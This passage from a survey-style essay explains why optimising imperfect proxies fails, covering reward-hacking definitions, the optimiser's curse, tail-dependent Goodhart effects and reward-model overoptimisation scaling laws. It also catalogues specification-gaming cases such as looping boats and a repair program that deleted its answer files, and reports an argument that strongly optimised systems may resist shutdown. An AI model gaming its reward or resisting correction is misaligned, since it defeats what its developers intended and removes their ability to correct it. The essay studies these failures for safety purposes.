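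In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 2.

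Even the harmless omission becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic every day and scores 1 on both measures. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. It gets 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true reward, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of their paper, the result still holds if we consider only policies close to optimal or close to some existing policy.

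The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and it describes only what an optimiser could do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. For example, the robot with the attic-only proxy may clean just one room, but if nobody would otherwise have cleaned the house, the owner has gained a clean attic.

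Marklund and colleagues therefore compare performance with a baseline value, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. Performance below the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how serious the harm is, they add an orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, for instance, such a course of events might be replacing a city built by players with randomly chosen blocks. The closer performance falls to the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is.

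*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition between the two. It considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This compares the optimum with a particular alternative, so it is closer to what a designer needs to know. But Marklund and colleagues point out that the reference policy may be very good, so a policy that does worse is not necessarily harmful.

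### Proxies that include every variable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers proxies that include some of the attributes people care about and omit others. Neth notes that a proxy can also use a different quantity that is correlated with what people want. Theorem 1 still applies to these proxies, because its proof requires the proxy to increase with its own attributes but does not use true utility. If people want x, the proxy is y, and the two compete for the same budget, optimisation drives x to its minimum, however closely x and y were correlated beforehand.

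Adding the missing variables to a proxy helps little if their weights are far too small. Suppose the designers of the recommendation service add diversity and well-being to the proxy, making it 10A + 10B + C + D. The optimiser now sets A and B to 7.04 each, and C and D to 0.70 each. Utility is 15.5, up from 14.1 but still below the 16 that the service started with.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about such proxies when the feasible attribute values are bounded (Theorem 6.1). It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If any state on this frontier has a utility of η or less, then some proxy that rises with every attribute leads a powerful optimiser to a utility of η or less. If no state on the frontier does, no such proxy guarantees a result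 that bad. In the recommendation example, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, for a utility of 10. So a proxy that includes all four attributes can lead to a lower utility than one that omits two of them.

In an example of their own, an automated restaurant manager has accurate data on the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and its criterion includes both. If the criterion weights the two wrongly, the manager can still serve as many meals as possible regardless of satisfaction. Including every attribute ensures that the result is on the frontier, where no attribute can be improved without worsening another. How useful this guarantee is depends on how bad the worst outcome on the frontier is.

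### Accuracy everywhere and accuracy on average

These examples might suggest that any imperfect proxy is dangerous, but a proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to optimise. Suppose the proxy P differs from true utility U by at most e in every state the optimiser can reach. Let s be the state with the highest proxy score and t the state with the highest true utility. Then:

U(s) ≥ P(s) − e ≥ P(t) − e ≥ U(t) − 2e

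The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no state scores higher on the proxy than s. The true value of s is therefore at most 2e below the best possible, no matter how many states there are or how thoroughly the optimiser searches them. The loss can reach 2e. If two options are truly worth 0.9 and 0.7, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions can give both a score of 0.8, and the optimiser may return the worse one, a loss of 0.2.

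We can also use this bound to judge when it is safe to leave a variable out. Adding a constant to a proxy doesn't change which state scores best, so only the amount the omitted part can vary matters. In the recommendation example, C + D can be anything from 0 to 14.1. If we add half of that range to the proxy, its error is at most 7.07, so the loss is at most 14.1. The actual loss is 5.9, the difference between 20 and 14.1. If diversity and well-being could together change utility by no more than 0.1, leaving them out could reduce utility by at most 0.1. Designers can safely ignore a variable when its whole possible range has little effect on utility, but not merely because it has varied little so far.

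Proxies are seldom accurate everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Even a single error can matter, as Cross and colleagues show with a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | True value | Value to the system |
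|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's values are exactly right in three of the four states. But the fourth has the highest score, so maximising these values causes the crash. If its values had been within 0.05 of the truth in every state, the bound would guarantee a true value of at least 0.8, and both trains would go straight.

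Theorem 4.1 of Cross and colleagues extends this to any finite number of states, with all values between 0 and 1. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power always leads to the worst state. If the states are not all equally good and none has a true value of 1, then a catastrophic proxy that disagrees with the truth in a share β of the states exists whenever β is large enough to allow one error. As in the railway example, the proof constructs such a proxy by changing the worst state's value to 1 and keeping all the other true values.

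The theorem becomes more worrying as the number of states grows, because if the average error over N equally weighted states is a, the error in a single state can be as large as N × a. Twenty switches, for example, have 1,048,576 possible settings. A proxy that is wrong about only one of them has an average error of at most about one in a million. A test of 10,000 random settings has about a 1 per cent chance of including that setting, but an optimiser that compares all the settings will always find it.

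The more states have a true value of 1, the more errors a proxy must contain before it guarantees disaster. If there are m such states, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them and also about the worst state, which makes m + 1 errors (provided that the true values include at least three different levels). If the proxy correctly gave even one of the perfect states a score of 1, the optimiser could choose that state. A proxy with fewer errors may still lead to disaster if a bad state ties with the perfect ones.

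Cross and colleagues also consider states that vary continuously, such as the positions of objects. They imagine a test that a proxy passes if it is very probably within a small tolerance of the truth at a randomly chosen point. They prove that if the test allows any error, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes it. This proxy follows the true values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst point, where it rises to 1.

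Limiting how fast the error can change makes any spike wider, and so easier to find by testing. This helps a lot in simple systems, but the benefit disappears quickly as the number of variables grows. Suppose all the variables run from 0 to 1 and the error changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. If the error is 1 at the worst point, it must exceed 0.1 everywhere within a distance of 0.09. With one variable, this region covers at least 9 per cent of the range, and a modest number of random tests would find it. With ten variables, it covers less than one ten-billionth of the space.

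The two results are consistent because the bound of 2e depends on the largest error anywhere, while the tests in Cross and colleagues' theorems limit only how often large errors occur. An optimiser does not choose states at random, so one large error matters if it occurs in a state the optimiser selects. But these theorems prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the thin spike is not a natural function, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each kind of proxy, which their model does not specify.

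Designers can usually measure only average accuracy, and only within the region they have examined. The designers of the recommendation service might have records only of states between the start and the point where all four attributes equal 5. Along that route, utility rises whenever the proxy does, so comparing the two would reveal no problem. Utility begins to fall only beyond that point, where the service has no records, and the optimiser continues because the proxy score is higher there.

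## Why searching harder selects errors in the criterion

A search can pick out errors even when the criterion is right on average. Suppose a city compares three bridge designs that would all cost the same to maintain. An engineer estimates the yearly saving from each. The true saving is zero, but her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of £100,000, and are as often too high as too low. The city builds the design with the highest estimate, which is £85,000 on average, and so expects a saving that doesn't exist.

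Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If each estimate is right on average, then over many such decisions:

average estimate of the chosen option ≥ average estimate of the best option = true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option

The first step holds because the chosen option always has the highest estimate, so on average that estimate is too high, or at best right. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Among equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by about 1.5 standard deviations of the estimation error with ten options, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

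Real differences between the options reduce the excess, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction gives an average excess of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for a random choice. Selection therefore still helps here, and its only drawback is that people expect too much of the chosen option. Selection leaves people worse off when the candidates with the most inflated scores are also worse than what they would have got without searching.

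### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

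- Regressional: the proxy only partly tracks the goal, so the top scores owe something to luck or to irrelevant qualities. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Children with many books at home get better marks, but delivering crates of books may not raise anyone's marks.
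- Adversarial: somebody who knows the criterion manipulates it. If a search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, the owners of poor pages buy links.

The optimiser's curse is the regressional form. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is the easiest to deal with, because people can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much to discount a high score. For example, if true values and errors vary equally and independently around zero, half of any score is error on average. People can estimate this discount from ordinary cases and apply it to the highest-scoring option.

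This doesn't work for the extremal form, because the problem doesn't appear in the ordinary cases. At the water plant, for example, a discount calculated from records of pump speeds above 1,200 revolutions per minute would not account for the bearing problem at 1,000. *Embedded Agency* compares the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

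A stronger search also reaches more extreme cases, even if no one intends it to. If some quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten candidates lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million lies about 4.9 above. A designer who has examined a few hundred candidates has almost certainly never seen one like that.

### Three possible answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a weighted average of true quality (60 per cent) and an irrelevant feature (40 per cent) that is strongest in answer C.

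| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average quality is 0.743. The proxy looks good on the model's ordinary answers, where its correlation with quality is 0.88. A designer who read 30 random answers would more likely than not see no C. But C has the highest proxy score, and Gans shows that if training optimises the proxy hard enough, the model writes only C and quality falls to 0.4.

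A milder search behaves differently, as we can work out from the same numbers (this extension is not in Gans's paper). Suppose the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The program keeps C if it appears at all, B only if all n answers are B, and A otherwise. The expected quality is therefore:

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

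| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of keeping C | Expected proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Drawing a few samples mainly replaces B with A, which raises both the proxy score and the quality. By the fourth sample, little B is left. From then on, the search mostly replaces A with C, and each replacement raises the proxy score by 0.02 and lowers the quality by 0.5. From 19 samples on, the result is worse than the model's first answer. The proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

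Gans's own method trains the model by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescaling, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Expected quality again rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. It is 0.86 at λ = 0.05, 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005. Gans proves that this training could never lower expected quality if the proxy equalled true quality, so the harm comes from the search and the proxy's error together.

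### How fast large errors thin out

With only three answers, we can find the turning point by listing them. For larger sets, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. It then examines how G changes among the candidates that score above a threshold on the proxy, as that threshold rises. A higher threshold corresponds to a harder search.

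The answer depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. The table gives the average true value of the candidates that clear the bar, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5).

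| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

At a bar of 10, a worthless candidate needs an error above 10 and a good one needs an error above 9. With normal errors, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly all the winners are good. With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 wherever the bar is, so raising the bar doesn't change the share of winners that are good. With power-law errors, the ratio is only 1.3. Almost all the winners then clear the bar because of a freak error, and they are hardly better than a random draw.

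El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average goal rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls back to its value without any search. They conclude that a high correlation between proxy and goal can be surprisingly poor protection when errors have thick tails. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14 per cent of candidates but no smaller share, and keeping the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

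This rule does not always apply, because it also depends on the tail of true quality. If true quality also follows a power law, and its tail is thicker than the error's, then an enormous score usually means enormous quality. Even when the error has the thicker tail, the harmful effect may appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appeared only when the search kept about one candidate in four million.

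Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort the possible outcomes into four cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top candidates but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. Normally distributed goals and errors give the benign case, provided the goal varies more than the error. The power-law results above count as weak by this definition because the goal falls only to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called them strong because further search did harm.

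Most of the earlier theorems assume that errors are independent of the goal, so bad candidates are no more likely than good ones to get an inflated score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but has its thickest tail for the worst candidates. As the score required for selection rises, the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

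Errors with thinner tails are not always safer. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. As the bar rises, the average goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. At high bars, raising the bar tenfold divides the average goal by about 300 for a power law like the one in the table, and by 10,000 for one with a noticeably thinner tail. Selection can also fail without a thick tail. In Gans's example, no error is larger than 0.28, but selection fails because the only answer with an inflated score is also the worst.

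A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such a link between errors and bad candidates can arise. In it, a recommender shows a user one item after another, and what the user asks for drifts towards what they have already seen. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while another setting reached 56,539. A designer who had checked only the correlation could therefore have chosen one of the worst settings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

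### When the criterion is a neural network

An engineer who reads the formula for energy per litre can notice that it has no term for the bearing. Designers can't check a criterion this way when it is a neural network, because they can't tell what it rewards by reading it.

An early demonstration came in 2015, when Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a trained image classifier's confidence as the criterion for a search over images. Their program started with random images, then repeatedly altered them and kept the versions that scored highest. It produced images that looked like coloured static or abstract patterns of stripes, which the classifier labelled as a cheetah or a starfish with more than 99 per cent confidence. When the researchers retrained a classifier of handwritten digits to reject such images, the same search found new ones.

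A classifier learns to separate the kinds of picture in its training data, but not to recognise a picture that belongs to none of them. Suppose a classifier reduces each picture to one number, x, with training pictures of cats near −1 and of dogs near +1. If its confidence in "dog" is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), it is 98 per cent confident at x = 1 and 99.9994 per cent confident at x = 3, where there were no training pictures. A search for the picture with the highest "dog" confidence therefore moves towards larger values of x, away from the training pictures of dogs.

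The reward models that developers use to train language models are networks of this kind. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read, and these scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

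The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that the language model was writing when people judged them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that high scores correlate with quality early in training, but strong optimisation then produces kinds of answers that the reward model's training data barely covered. For these answers, superficial features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score. A reward model may also give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that all reward hacking comes from reducing complicated human aims to simple scores and optimising those scores hard.

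### How reward models fail under optimisation

Measuring the damage directly would require people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

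To compare the two methods on one scale, they measured how far each had moved the language model from its starting point, using the KL divergence. If p₀(z) is the original probability of answer z and p(z) is the new one, then:

KL = sum over all answers of p(z) × ln(p(z)/p₀(z))

It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two answers tie, which gives 0.64 for four samples and 3.6 for a hundred. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

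best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With both methods, as in the three-answer example, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. For example, if the gold score peaked at ten samples, the formula implies that the gain would be gone at about 740 samples. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

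Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score did not start to fall earlier. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

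Gao, Schulman and Hilton mostly attribute the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They also describe how the causal form could arise. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect to see the adversarial form, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the formulas may break down for models that can do so.

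The study's main limitation is its gold model, which is itself a network trained on human judgements, so people might dislike an answer that it scores highly. Errors that the gold model and the proxies share do not show up in the curves, which probably makes the proxies look better than they are. The study is therefore convincing evidence that optimising one network's scores can lower another's, but developers can't use it to work out how much they can optimise before human readers start to find the answers worse.

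Later work has found the same pattern in some newer methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Smaller models and models that stayed closer to their starting point relied more on length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The model can still exploit errors in the criterion, even though the criterion is only implicit in the training.

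The most recent measurements also show how the result depends on the amount of comparison data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper limit on performance for a given amount of data and a given KL divergence, and prove that a suitable procedure can reach it. They tested their formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation and did better than other formulas, both for best-of-n sampling and for a method that reweights answers as Gans's does. The formula should help developers decide whether to collect more comparisons or optimise harder. But the test again used a model in place of people, and the formula may not fit as closely outside the measured range.

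### Training that never reaches the optimum

Many theorems about proxies describe completed searches, whereas real training stops well short of the best possible score. If the harm came only at the optimum, it would matter little in practice. This objection is partly right. With ten samples in the three-answer example, the search has closed most of the gap to the highest proxy score, and the answers are still better than they would be without the search.

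But the decline begins long before the search reaches the optimum. In that example it starts at the fifth sample, when the program still keeps A about nine times in ten. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the peak and the fall in ordinary training runs, none of which had found the highest-scoring answers possible.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective the "objective satisfaction assumption". They agree with the objection that this assumption is false, but they argue that this makes the problem worse. The model then differs from what its designers wanted for two reasons: the objective is not quite what they wanted, and the model does not quite satisfy it.

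They divide the second gap into three parts, all measured by the loss on the situations that the model will meet in use:

- optimisation error: the trained model's loss minus the loss of the model that best fits the training data
- estimation error: the loss of the model that best fits the training data minus the loss of the best model of the same design
- approximation error: the loss of the best model of that design minus the lowest loss any function could achieve

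The three parts always add up to the total gap, because the intermediate terms cancel. Maier and colleagues also say that none of the parts can be negative, but the optimisation error can be. Suppose the losses are 0.15 for the trained model, 0.20 for the best fit to the training data, 0.12 for the best model of that design and 0.10 for the best possible function. The optimisation error is then −0.05, because the best fit has learned quirks of the training data that the trained model hasn't. Stopping short of the best fit can therefore bring a model closer to its objective. The total gap is still positive, at 0.05, so their conclusion that real models don't fully satisfy their objectives holds.

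The estimation error matters most for Maier and colleagues' argument, because limited training data acts as a second faulty criterion. For example, if nearly all the insects in a model's training photographs are on leaves, the model may learn to associate insects with leaves and then fail to recognise an insect on another background. The training loss doesn't penalise this association. They apply the results on tails to the estimation error as well as to the gap between the objective and what the designers wanted.

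The rest of the argument depends increasingly on conjecture. The results on tails have been proved only for particular distributions, and they treat optimisation as drawing candidates at random and keeping the top scorers. This describes best-of-n sampling, but gradient descent changes one network step by step and may never come near an isolated error. Maier and colleagues argue, without proof, that no formula can fully capture what people want. They also call the strong case, in which further optimisation does harm, a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. This worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured the tails of those errors, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can without a formula for the goal.

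Their last step is the most speculative. They expect that strongly optimised systems able to act on their own will come to resist correction, and that people will eventually lose control of them. The systems would resist because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. They cite as early signs experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down, but also cite philosophers who dispute the reasoning. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation. But if they are right that nobody can locate the point where harm begins, developers can't tell whether a given limit is safely below it.

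## Recorded cases, from evolved circuits to language models

Engineers saw automatic searches return strange solutions long before anyone proved theorems about proxies. Many of the early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which imitate breeding. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, makes randomly altered copies of the best ones, and repeats this for many generations. Only the score guides the search, as only the loss guides gradient descent.

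Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). People usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or an automatic score.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip whose internal connections can be rearranged by software. He selected for the ability to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations the chip did so perfectly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Its performance also got worse when Thompson disabled elements that had no connection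 to the main circuit, apparently because they influenced the rest through some kind of electromagnetic coupling.

A digital designer treats each element as a switch and ignores the electromagnetic effects of its neighbours. The algorithm scored circuits on a physical chip, so any physical effect that raised the score could survive into the next generation. The tests covered only one chip in one room. The circuit performed the stated task, but it would be useless as a product that has to work in thousands of copies.

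Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself, so they rewarded circuits for an oscillating output. They found that one successful circuit was a radio receiver that generated no signal of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The criterion measured only the output, not its origin, and Bird and Layzell had not thought of the computers as part of the experiment.

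### Faulty simulators and faulty tests

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft that land on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Programs scored higher if they stopped the plane smoothly, with little mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. A simulator calculated the stress from the braking force. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

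The simulator stored the force in a limited amount of memory, where numbers too large to fit roll over to zero. With 16 binary digits, for example, the largest possible number is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The evolved software braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress. A simulator like this can be accurate for every force that a sensible brake produces, and its programmer has little reason to check any others.

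GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs. In one set of experiments, it scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers found that the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the text files. Nobody had considered how the scoring program would handle missing files, and it gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, so all the other candidates got full marks too.

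The collections by Lehman and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues contain many more cases of this kind:

| Criterion | Solution returned | What the designers had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of a virtual creature over ten seconds | A tall, rigid body that falls over | Moving fast requires walking or crawling |
| Height of the bottom face of a red Lego block | Turning the block upside down | The face is high only if the block is on top of another |
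| Whether a program's output list is in order | Always returning an empty list | The program returns the numbers it received |
| Low energy in a physical model of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | Atoms can't overlap |
| A person's judgement, from a camera image, of whether a robot hand is grasping an object | Holding the hand between the camera and the object | The image shows whether the hand is touching the object |

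Anyone who looks at the result can see what went wrong in the first four cases. The robot hand is harder, because a person judged its success by looking at the result.

The best-known case is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2016. They wanted a network to finish the race quickly, and it was trained with rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, which were meant to encourage it towards the finish. The trained network instead steered the boat in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Suppose finishing is worth 100 points and each circle 30. Four circles are then worth more than finishing, and the boat can keep circling until time runs out.

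Designers call such intermediate rewards "shaping". Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designers give every position s a value Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The rewards on any closed loop then add up to zero, because the boat ends where it started. The rewards from the green blocks did not cancel in this way. The designers had considered what the blocks would earn a boat on its way to the finish, but not one that never got there. The problem was easy to see by watching the boat but would have been hard to find in the network's weights.

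Unintended solutions can also arise without rewards or simulators. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a network that John Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training criterion was accuracy on labelled images. Some hospitals in the data had far more pneumonia patients than others, and the network learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. This raised its accuracy on those hospitals' images but didn't help elsewhere, and Zech and colleagues discovered the problem when the network did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

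### Are these just bugs?

Some of these cases are plainly bugs. A programmer could correct Feldt's simulator in a few minutes, and the bug doesn't show that braking is hard to specify. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is a false assumption, and that designs for the real world contain false assumptions too. The designers of a traffic-routing system, for instance, might assume that the road network's software has no security flaws. Such assumptions usually go unstated because nobody thought of the detail.

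An optimiser's search can find bugs that ordinary use does not. When researchers at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game Q*bert, it found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without advancing the game to the second. The platforms then blink and the score climbs rapidly. The best score by any such program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

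Correcting one error may also lead the search to another. After the algorithm put all the carbon atoms in one place, the physicists changed their model to forbid it. The next search returned a structure that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

The collections don't show how often any of this happens, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's public list, introduced in her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, combined several older lists and invited readers to send in more. It accepted only behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. By 2020 it had about 60 entries, which would indicate a serious hazard if they came from 600 projects but would be a curiosity if they came from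 six million.

Selection can also make such results look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers normally treat them as a nuisance, fix the error and never publish the result. Any list also omits the cases that nobody noticed.

### Good solutions nobody expected

Regions of the search space that nobody has examined can also contain good designs. NASA engineers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna for a mission that launched three small satellites in 2006. The algorithm selected designs by their simulated radio performance and returned a small crooked wire, like a bent paper clip, that an engineer would probably not have thought to draw. The engineers built it, measured its performance, and sent it into space.

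Researchers can easily mistake such a solution for a trick. Babak Hodjat once tested an evolutionary system on a digital logic problem, and it returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues suspected a scoring error and tried the solution on every possible input. It was right every time because it exploited the order in which the system applied its rules. In another experiment, a team wanted a six-legged robot to learn many ways of walking in case it was damaged, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. For the case in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible, the search returned a robot that lay on its back and walked on its elbows.

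So the strangeness of a solution is not evidence that it is bad. Krakovna and colleagues place useful and harmful surprises on one spectrum, depending on how correct the specification is, and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. This seems too pessimistic for the antenna and the logic problem, where people could check the solution independently of the search, but it is more accurate where no such check exists.

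### Mathematics with a weak checker

One recent project produced both discoveries and tricks with the same method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary algorithm from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's candidates are computer programs, and a language model writes the altered copies. The user supplies a verifier, another program that scores the candidates.

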